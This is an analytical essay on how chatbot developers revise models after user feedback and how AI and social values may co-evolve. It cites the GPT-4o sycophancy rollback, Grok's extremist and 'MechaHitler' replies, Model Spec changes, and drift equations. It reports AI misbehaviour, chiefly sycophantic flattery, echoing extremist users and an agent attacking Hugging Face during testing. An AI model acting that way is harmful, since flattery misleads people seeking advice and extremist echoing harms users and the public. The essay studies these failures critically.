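Philosophers of technology have long studied how inventions change moral views. Tsjalling Swierstra, who writes about "technomoral change", warns against judging a new technology only by today's morals, because the technology may change them. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra describe how technology can change moral views by altering the choices people have, their relationships with one another, or how they see a situation. Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina treat values as tools that people carry over from past experience and revise when they are inadequate for a new situation.

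The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, gave women reliable control over whether they became pregnant. This weakened a practical reason for condemning sex before marriage. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said such sex was wrong fell from about two-thirds in 1969 to about half in 1973.

It is hard to say how much of this the pill caused, because abortion law and the women's movement were changing society in the same years. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz compared states that gave young unmarried women access to the pill at different times. They concluded that the pill helped women marry later and enter professions such as law and medicine. Caitlin Myers later reexamined the period and attributed the delay in marriage and motherhood mainly to legal abortion.

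Unlike the contraceptive pill, a chatbot can comment on the choices it makes possible. Women on the pill heard what to think about sex from friends, priests and magazines, whereas a woman who asks a chatbot to help her leave her husband may also hear from it that she is right to go. Drug companies lowered the pill's hormone dose after users reported side effects, but when developers retrain a chatbot on users' reactions, they can change the moral advice it gives.

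Television also presented moral views, and producers adjusted their programs to the ratings. But people wrote those programs, and everyone who watched a program saw the same thing. A chatbot gives each user a different answer that no person has read beforehand, so critics may have no shared broadcast to object to.

### What history can establish

Cases like the pill show that a product can help change moral views within a few years, which is good evidence against the view that values are too deeply held for technology to affect. They can't show how likely this is, since historians write about the pill because so much changed around it, and few people study the inventions that left morals unchanged. No economy in history could have run without human labor, so the oil states are at best a loose analogy for gradual disempowerment.

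Past cases are most informative when some people got a technology later than others, as with the pill in different states or Go programs in the Korean army. Chatbots spread to much of the world within months, leaving fewer such gaps. Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, but only for about a month, far too short a time to detect a change in values.

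## How companies revise deployed models after public reaction and usage data

Developers keep changing chatbots after release, sometimes within days of a complaint. These revisions are one of the main ways people's reactions to an AI system affect its next version, and companies have published a partial record of them.

A revision starts with signals that something is wrong or could be better. Some come from the product, such as thumbs-up ratings, the share of users who return, and problems found by software that scans conversations. Companies also run A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Other signals come from outside, through complaints, press reports, lawsuits and regulators.

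When public reaction or usage data point to a problem, staff look for the cause and choose a change. The quickest is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Retraining takes longer but can change behavior that instructions don't fix. The company can also rewrite the document that describes how the model should behave, or withdraw the model. After releasing a change, the company checks its effect and uses people's reactions to guide the next revision.

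| Step | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|
| Signals | Public complaints, press reports and lawsuits, but few internal numbers |
| Diagnosis | The company's own explanation, if it publishes one |
| Change | New behavior documents and some system prompts, but not the reward signals or their weights |
| Release | Short release notes |
| Check | Test results that the company selects, and tests that outsiders run themselves |

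Companies' accounts of model revisions are good evidence of what changed and when, because users would notice a false date. They are weaker evidence of why the model changed, because companies choose which failures to explain, often after the press has reported them, and outsiders can't retrain the model without the suspected cause to see whether the failure disappears. Outsiders also can't count the complaints a company received and ignored.

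### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented revision is OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The update combined several changes, including a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. A week later, OpenAI explained that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

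Several small changes to the balance between the signals used to score a model's answers could each pass their separate tests and still, in combination, make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks score them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

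OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests before release measured it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The A/B test couldn't substitute for a sycophancy test because it mainly measured whether people liked the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but thought it notable that OpenAI had published one at all.

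OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good. It said it was taking more care because people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, a change it described as AI and society having "co-evolved". Flattery can do real harm to someone seeking advice on whether to leave a marriage, whereas it might only annoy someone who is debugging software.

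### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users protested on Reddit and X. Some had built their work around the older model, and others described losing it as losing a friend. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and he later called the sudden removal a mistake. The following week, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal.

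Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o in April, then to restore GPT-4o in August, even though it flattered users more than its replacement, GPT-5. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to draw out flattery had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%.

The protesters had used GPT-4o for up to fifteen months, so using it had partly shaped their preference for it. Their complaint was still legitimate, because a writer who loses a tool that worked well has a real grievance, however she came to like it. But the protest is poor evidence that GPT-4o was better than its replacement for someone who had used neither. OpenAI could have tested this by giving both models, without labels, to people who were new to chatbots.

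GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates demand, because only paying customers could choose the model, and they had to select it from a menu instead of using the newer default. OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice, compared with the 90 days it later gave users of another model, o3.

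OpenAI also kept adjusting the tone of the replacements. It made ChatGPT's default model more conversational in January 2026 and more "measured and grounded" in February. In early March it reduced the model's caveats in response to user feedback, and two weeks later it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A model might learn to write teasers if its training rewarded replies that kept people chatting, but OpenAI did not explain what caused them.

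OpenAI was still trying to reduce flattery eighteen months after the original episode. On October 29, 2026, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people who use ChatGPT free, on the cheap Go plan or without signing in. According to the notice, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. The subscribers' version may have been less flattering to begin with, or subscribers may have liked it as it was.

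### Grok's changes in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs its chatbot Grok on the social network X, where anyone can read Grok's replies to other people. Its mistakes therefore become public faster than those in private chats.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorization, bypassing its review process. The company reversed the change, began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

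In June, Musk asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but true. In early July, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction. Four days later, xAI apologized and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and had exposed Grok to outdated instructions. One of them told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo users with extremist views.

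The new Grok 4 model then had two more problems. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's scandal and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI changed the system prompt again so that Grok would base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

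The surname problem is a small feedback loop that needed no retraining. People mocked what one version had written, and a later version used the mockery as information about itself. Outsiders can also use the published prompts to see some of xAI's edits and test their effects, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with the instruction behind Grok's lean on abortion. But the prompts don't show what xAI rewarded in training or who asked for a change.

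Musk also collected public input when he asked for "divisive facts," but only from people who follow him and wanted to reply. This excluded anyone who had left X because of him.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

A company can avoid this problem with a survey because it chooses whom to ask. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where good behavior is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

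OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech, including political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

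The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 interpreted the Spec. Where the wording was vague, GPT-5 could have relied on what people tend to like, and the result would look like agreement with the Spec.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In the other, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought GPT-5's rankings closer to people's. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether the participants would have recognized their own views in them.

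LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists some of the outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants wanted it to allow more political content tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI refused because this could help someone run individually targeted campaigns on a large scale. It also put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults, although participants supported allowing it.

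OpenAI had a good reason to overrule the participants on tailored political content. The danger comes from millions of tailored messages, but participants judged one answer at a time, and a single message written for nurses in Ohio looks harmless. The case also shows that the survey did little to constrain OpenAI, which chose the prompts, supplied the answers, and decided which results to act on. OpenAI also expected changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules to be the least likely to pass.

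### Rewriting the behavior documents

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it often since then.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | More emphasis on customization and intellectual freedom |
| September 2025 | Principles for agents that act on a user's behalf, and clarifications from public input |
| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania, isolation and emotional reliance |
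| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | More on teenagers' relationships with chatbots, false premises and the model's limits |
| October 2026 | Five core values, new guidance on memory and human oversight, and far less on style |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals, so lawsuits and bad publicity can influence these revisions by design. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the US Federal Trade Commission then opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. The guidance on delusions and reliance came two months after the lawsuit. The timing suggests that legal pressure played a part, though OpenAI had also consulted mental health experts about how its models should respond to people in distress.

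Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that it usually aims for behavior up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. It treats learned behavior that conflicts with the Spec as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the model or the Spec. Changing the Spec is reasonable when the Spec is wrong, but it could also turn a habit nobody intended into official policy because people had grown used to it.

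In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized OpenAI's guidance for its models around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* connects the update to the scrutiny that followed an OpenAI agent's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old line by line. He found the two similar in philosophy and in practice, and complained that many of the new examples were too easy to help a model with hard cases.

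OpenAI dropped most of its rules on style, a small change that matters for co-evolution, because it now considers each user's feedback and context the best evidence of the style that suits them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remains a firmer rule. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one unasked to please them. This lets tone adapt to a user while protecting the content of the answer. Tone and content will be hard to separate in personal advice, where a word such as "toxic" affects the tone and also passes judgment.

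Anthropic has rewritten its constitution less often. It published the first version in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude had struggled to apply the original instructions to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The legal scholar Yuval Shany (*In Claude We Trust?*, 2026) points out that the 2023 text referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the term "human rights" does not appear in the 84-page new version. The new text covers privacy, equal treatment and political freedom, but other rights, such as freedom of religion, have no clear place in it.

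Anthropic's new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists "several Claude models" as contributors. Anthropic had trained those models on earlier statements of its values, so those statements had some influence on the new constitution before any user reacted to it.

An early outside test suggests that Anthropic's constitution affects its models' behavior. Researchers divided the document into 205 rules and found that newer models, which Anthropic had trained on it, broke the rules much less often than older models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026). The newer models were also generally more capable, which may explain part of the improvement.

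There is no clear record of a further revision to the constitution in the rest of 2026, but Anthropic changed its rules for users. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* describes a usage policy, in force from November 12, that followed cases of misuse. A French advertising company had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic responded by adding a section on deceptive operations. The policy also forbids prolonged, pointless cruelty towards Claude. A company can respond to what it observes by asking people to behave differently, as well as by changing the model.

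### A revision ordered by the state

China's rules on chatbots that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally have been in force since July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft for public comment in December 2025. The draft required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of dependence, and have a human take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide.

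The draft would also have stopped companies from training models on users' conversations without separate consent. This would have weakened the feedback loop at its source, which none of the voluntary revisions above attempted. Since every company would have had to comply, none would have lost users to a more flattering competitor by doing so.

A company that follows its users' wishes probably wouldn't interrupt its most devoted users every two hours. The regulator could require these interruptions because it doesn't need users' approval, but that also leaves users little chance of reversing a rule that harms them. The draft also required content to respect "core socialist values", so rules meant to protect users from emotional manipulation would also limit which ideas they could encounter.

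### Whose reactions count

When a company revises a model based on ratings and usage, the people who use it most have the most influence. Suppose 100 heavy users have 20 conversations a day each and 900 light users have one. The heavy users are a tenth of the people but account for 69% of the conversations. If 80% of them prefer a warmer model, compared with 30% of light users, and everyone rates the same share of their conversations, then 64% of ratings will favor the warmer model, although only 35% of people prefer it. People who disliked the product enough to leave don't appear in the ratings.

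If the company then makes the model warmer, more of the light users who prefer a plainer one may leave. The next round of ratings will favor warmth by a larger margin even if nobody has changed their mind. An analyst who looked only at the ratings could mistake this for a change in what people want from AI.

Users' short-term reactions can mislead a company about speed as well as flattery. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 thought before answering because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. Users notice a delay immediately, but they may never learn that a slower answer would have been right. The same update accidentally reduced thinking time in the "extended" setting, which people choose when accuracy matters most, and OpenAI did not restore it until 25 days later.

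A company could correct for this by asking users a month later whether an answer had helped. Such surveys would be slow, and many people wouldn't respond, but they would come closer than clicks to capturing users' considered judgment.

### The case for revising quickly

Without revision, harmful models would stay in use. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o three days after it finished releasing the sycophantic update, far sooner than a court or legislature could have acted. In June 2025 it withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model within a week, after automated monitoring found that more of its output was being flagged. Such corrections will be needed however much companies test, because some problems appear only when millions of people use a model in ways nobody anticipated.

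Revision also lets people refuse a change. The users who wanted GPT-4o back had no formal say at OpenAI, but they could complain publicly and cancel their subscriptions, and the company restored the model within days. Even if the model had influenced their tastes, that seems a poor reason to ignore them, because a developer could dismiss any objection from its users on the same grounds.

The April episode is also evidence that people can still judge a product that has influenced them. Many ChatGPT users recognized the flattery within a weekend and objected to it, although they had used earlier versions of the same model for almost a year.

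But they were comparing it with a version they had used the week before. If OpenAI had introduced the same flattery in ten small steps over a year, each step might have passed its A/B test, and few people would have remembered how the model used to answer. Companies could look for such slow changes by testing each new version against one at least a year older, as well as against the version it replaces.

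## How much a few developers can steer social values

When a company revises a chatbot, the change can reach everyone who uses it within days. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) cites 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Many of them arrived because Google builds Gemini into Android and Chrome. Google hasn't explained what it counts as an active user. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Meta claimed over a billion monthly users for Meta AI in autumn 2025, and notes that weekly and monthly counts aren't comparable.

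Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* gives comparable estimates for May 2026 from the research firm Sensor Tower.

| Assistant | Monthly users, 25 markets | Share of global market |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.11 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% |
| Grok | – | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek | – | 3.2% |
| Meta AI | – | 2.5% |

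Three American companies hold about 84% of the market. Each app's share seems to be its user count divided by the total for all the apps, so a person who uses two apps counts twice. Meta AI's 2.5% would be about 60 million people, far below Meta's own figure, probably because the estimate leaves out the assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram.

OpenAI has also claimed, in a single sentence, that people spend four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app and four times as long as in all other AI apps combined. Both can be true only if people spend almost no time in the remaining apps.

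### A fixed point that pulls every user

Reach becomes influence over values only if assistants pull their users somewhere. In the base model of Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant's pull fades once its picture of the user's values is accurate. An extension adds C, a fixed set of values that the developer gives to every assistant. At each step the assistant's picture now moves towards the user at the usual learning rate, λ, and towards C at a rate that can be called c. If the user's values are V, the picture settles at:

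(λV + cC) / (λ + c)

The picture matches the user only if she already agrees with C. Otherwise the assistant keeps pulling her towards C for as long as she uses it, even if nothing else changes. The strength of this developer pull is the AI influence strength, α, times c/(λ + c). If α, λ and c are all 0.1, the pull is 0.05.

Self-reliance (+1) suits people in the town, while deference (−1) suits people in the fishing village. The developer has chosen a neutral C of 0. People learn from local conditions at a rate of 0.05, and the developer pulls them towards 0 just as strongly. If residents of the two places never meet, their values settle at +0.5 and −0.5. If they also influence each other at a strength of 0.05, their values settle at +0.25 and −0.25.

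A neutral developer can therefore harm both groups, because their values end up suiting their surroundings less well. If the developer set C to 0.6 instead, the same equations would put the unconnected groups at +0.8 and −0.2. The gap between them would be the same as with a neutral C, because it depends on the strength of the pull and not on C, but the midpoint would move from 0 to 0.3.

The equations also give a rough measure of how far a developer can steer people's values. If the developer changes C, everyone eventually moves by a fraction of that change. The fraction is the developer pull divided by the sum of the developer pull and the learning rate. If both are 0.05, it's a half. If the developer pull is only 0.005 and the learning rate is still 0.05, it's about 9%. People should be harder to steer on matters where experience corrects them quickly, such as how to treat a colleague,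 than on matters they rarely face, such as assisted dying.

With several developers, the result depends on how much their values differ. If the townspeople used an assistant with a C of +1 and the villagers used one with a C of −1, nobody's values would change. If ten companies all chose roughly the same C, they would affect people much as a monopoly would.

### Whether different companies' models share values

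Early studies of models that are now obsolete found that their answers leaned in a similar direction. As Tomašev and colleagues summarize them, Santurkar and others reported in 2023 that preference training moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people. Durmus and others found in the same year that models' default answers came closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries.

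The largest later comparison covers 21 models and 15,000 people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, surveyed representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked a favorite from four answers to each. Three answers were designed to express different values, and the fourth was a Meta model's default answer.

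Zhang and colleagues scored the choices on two dimensions from Inglehart and Christian Welzel's research. One contrasts religion and tradition with reason and social change, and the other contrasts economic and physical security with individual autonomy. In every country, people's scores centered on the balanced answers, with a substantial share in each direction. The models wrote their own answers to the same requests, and in English nearly all of them leaned towards reason and autonomy. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

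Many of the other 59% were near the middle, so they didn't necessarily hold opposite values. Some of the spread among people is probably noise. If the requests were split evenly between the dimensions, each person's score on a dimension rested on about seven choices at most, while each model's rested on about 21. Noise would make people look more varied than models, but it wouldn't make all the models lean the same way.

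The lean also depended on language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards tradition and security in Hindi. One company's model can therefore pull people in different countries towards somewhat different points. The extension with one fixed C leaves this out.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Ten leading models responded to 3,000 dilemmas, and each model's profile recorded how often it chose options expressing each of ten values. The profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. But two models that each favor benevolence in 30% of dilemmas get the same score for it even if they favor it in different dilemmas. The dilemmas may also make some values the sensible choice more often, which would raise the correlations. The models agreed less on a questionnaire about values, where Gemini was the outlier with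 an average correlation of 0.70.

Answers can also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to values. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported that they formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reexamined those answers and found one dominant image followed by many rare ones. It also found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas passed the original threshold for calling two answers alike. The reexamination leaves open whether models are homogeneous, but it shows that the best-known example overstated their similarity.

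Other measurements show differences between models, including between versions from one company. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) estimates how much weight 23 models give to five values. The weight on equity was 0.07, 0.18 and 0.24 for three versions of Claude Opus, and 0.20 for Grok. A user who stayed with Claude through those versions may have seen a bigger change than one who switched to Grok, unless the differences are noise in the test.

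Grok's stance on abortion changed sharply between versions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July by having simulated users of five political identities discuss abortion with each model. With users who presented themselves as strongly liberal, the average stance score of Grok's answers fell from about 9.2 to 4.4 on the study's scale. The drop is large, although the averages rest on only 34 and 44 answers, because Grok often took no position, and one AI model did all the scoring. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, so the change took less than a year and a half. This suggests that a developer can move C faster than a population's values normally change.

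The evidence fits a shared lean in everyday advice better than identical views on every subject. Companies' models also differ in how strongly they can influence people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found Claude the most persuasive on political issues and Grok the least. Instructing the models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT much less persuasive. Market share alone therefore wouldn't show how much influence a developer has, even if every company had the same values.

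### How values get into a model

Developers deliberately choose some of a model's values. Behavior documents are the clearest case, since companies publish them and train models to follow them. OpenAI, for example, chose not to allow tailored political content.

Other values enter a model by accident, through the training text or the pool of raters. Zhang and colleagues point out that they can also enter through the answers raters choose from. In their example, someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, but if the model offers only secular replies, raters can't choose a religious one, and the company never learns that anyone wanted it. On average across the models tested, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one that stressed security 30% of the time.

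This makes the feedback loop narrower than it looks. A company could recruit raters from every country and religion, train faithfully on their choices, and still reproduce the previous model's lean. The company's intent matters when assigning blame, but the lean influences users in the same way whether or not anyone intended it.

Governments also make demands of AI developers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models, which is itself a political judgment. A company can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt or behavior document. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued instructions for carrying out the order and gave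 agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order doesn't cover the chatbots that the public uses, but a company that wants federal contracts might adjust the model it sells to everyone, since separate versions cost money. It is unclear whether any company has done so.

Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical document, companies should test their models on at least 500 questions that the models should refuse, and the models should refuse at least 95% of them. On a separate list, which includes questions about China's political system and history, models may refuse no more than 5%. To comply, a chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject. A national standard that builds on this document took effect in November 2025.

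An elected government has a better claim than a company to set rules for everyone, but any government has a motive to protect itself from criticism. The Chinese rules show how directly a state can set C when it controls which models may operate. They are not evidence of how far citizens have come to share the values in the answers, since readers may privately disbelieve approved answers.

### The objection from legitimacy

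Suppose a Brazilian Catholic asks a chatbot for comfort after her mother's death and gets sensible secular advice. She may find it helpful and never wonder what else it could have offered. Neither she nor anyone who represents her had a say in the chatbot's secular default, which its developer applies to millions of other mourners. The objection is that developers shouldn't have such power over what people come to care about without their consent, or at least some way for them to contest it.

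The objection that a company is influencing people's values without a vote applies even if the company's values are good. A benevolent developer who nudged everyone towards kindness would still be deciding for other people. Newspapers and churches also influence values without a vote, but their readers and members usually know what they stand for, whereas a chatbot's users often don't know what values it promotes.

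Developers can fairly reply that a model has to behave in some way by default. If it adopted each user's values, it would flatter people and hold them to their past views. It is more useful to ask whether people can stop using a model, change its defaults or help choose them.

### Competition and open models

People switch chatbots. According to Business Standard, ChatGPT's share of the global market fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, reports that 20% of chatbot users were using at least two of the apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. They can compare answers, which makes a developer's slant easier to notice.

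Users don't appear to choose assistants by their values, though. Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* quotes a Sensor Tower executive who links Gemini's growth partly to Android and Claude's to demand from professionals, researchers and software developers. A person who picks an assistant because it came with her phone or writes good code also gets its values. And if most models lean the same way, switching between them won't avoid that bias. Competition protects people better against one company's eccentric or extreme views than against assumptions the whole industry shares.

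Competition by values would also have a drawback. In the two-group example, matching each group with a like-minded assistant keeps both groups' values as they are. This would preserve the values that suit a community, but also its prejudices.

Open models, which anyone can download and retrain, let a religious community or a small country build its own assistant. But the open models among the 21 that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned the same way as the commercial ones, and retraining doesn't reliably change that. When the researchers trained models on ordinary preference data, even from a diverse set of raters, four standard methods struggled to move them towards values such as tradition.

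Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to ask a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%. Training on choices among these more varied answers worked substantially better than training on answers drawn independently from all 21 models. The team has released 233,319 comparisons collected this way. These results are good evidence that developers can correct the lean if they want to, but they don't give developers a reason to do so.

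### Steering by users

The same experiment suggests that models can express many values they don't offer unprompted. A user can ask for a Catholic perspective or save an instruction to always get one. Researchers who study pluralism in AI call this flexibility "steerable" pluralism. They distinguish it from showing every user a range of reasonable answers and from giving answers in proportion to how common each opinion is in a population.

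In the equations, steering makes the assistant give more weight to the user. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the developer pull falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the two groups end up at about +0.71 and −0.71 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. But steering also risks sycophancy, because an assistant that follows its user more closely is more likely to repeat her own views to her.

Steering works better for some people than for others. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) finds that models imitate the values of some countries more accurately than those of others, on two international surveys. A user from a country whose values models imitate poorly may ask for her own culture's view and receive a stereotype. Steering also requires people to know that an answer favors certain values, and the mourner in the example had no reason to suspect this.

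### Public input and written commitments

In 2023 Anthropic tested whether the public could write a chatbot's principles. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. It then trained one model on the rules with broad support and another on its own constitution. Tomašev and colleagues report that the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on standard tests.

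This experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, showed that public input needn't make a model worse. It also showed that such input may change little. Only about half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's, yet the two models expressed similar political views, perhaps because both started from the same pretrained model. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of a commercial model. The company had chosen the participants' country and the method for combining their votes, and it decided what to adopt. OpenAI kept the same kind of control over its later survey on the Model Spec, so public input of this sort gives companies better information without giving the public power over them.

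Companies have also made commitments in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be wary of making the world's views more alike, and notes that nudging people towards its own opinions could have an outsized effect because it talks to so many of them. OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule on objectivity and also says that the model shouldn't have its own agenda.

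Written commitments help because outsiders can test models against them, but they're easiest to apply to subjects that everyone recognizes as political. A model can decline to take sides on abortion and still assume, when someone asks about a career or an aging parent, that personal freedom matters more than duty. Zhang and colleagues found the lean they reported in everyday requests like these. Written commitments also can't bind a company that decides to rewrite them.

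### The missing measurement

The evidence above concerns models' outputs and how many people use them. No study seems to have measured whether a developer's choice of values has changed the values of a population. Experiments show that conversations with AI can change people's opinions on policies, and surveys show which way models' answers lean. Inferring a population-wide shift from these findings would require knowing how strongly developers' choices influence people over years of ordinary use, which is unknown.

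The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022, so nearly all of its answers predate ChatGPT, which makes them a useful baseline. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses this wave to evaluate GPT-5.4 and three other models. If later waves showed people moving towards the models' positions, that would be some evidence that the models had influenced them. But many rich countries were already moving towards secular and self-expressive values, so the models may lean in the direction that people were going anyway.

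An abrupt change in one company's model would make a better test. Researchers could ask regular Grok users their views on abortion before and after xAI releases a version that answers questions about it differently, and compare them with similar people who use ChatGPT throughout. The survey would have to begin before anyone outside xAI knew what the new version would say.

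## What could anchor values outside the loop

A survey of Grok users could show how far a developer had moved people's values, but not whether the change was an improvement. To judge that, people need a standard that did not come from the influence between them and the AI. An external anchor would provide one. Agreement between people and AI cannot replace it, as a two-equation model shows.

### Circular drift in two equations

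Let h be people's position on some question of value and m the AI's, both on the same scale. At each step, people move a share a of the way towards the AI, and the AI moves a share b of the way towards people:

h(t + 1) = h(t) + a(m(t) − h(t))

m(t + 1) = m(t) + b(h(t) − m(t))

The model is only illustrative, and nobody has measured a or b. It simplifies the model by Tomašev and colleagues by leaving out neighbors, random changes of mind and anything the user learns from their surroundings.

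The gap between people and AI shrinks at every step. If they start at h₀ and m₀, they meet at:

(b × h₀ + a × m₀) / (a + b)

Say people start at 0 and the AI at 1. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, they meet at 0.25. If the two shares are swapped, they meet at 0.75. Either way, the AI ends up matching people's values perfectly, and a survey of its users would reveal no problem. The meeting point depends only on where each side began and how readily each gave way, and neither has any bearing on whether 0.25 is better than 0.75.

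The model can also include random events, such as a scandal or a popular film, that shift people's values by about 0.01 at each step. With the original shares, three-quarters of every shift becomes permanent, because nothing pulls people and AI back to their earlier values. Shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out, but the typical distance from the first meeting point still grows without limit, from 0.075 after 100 steps to 0.75 after 10,000. The typical gap between people and AI stays at about 0.01 throughout.

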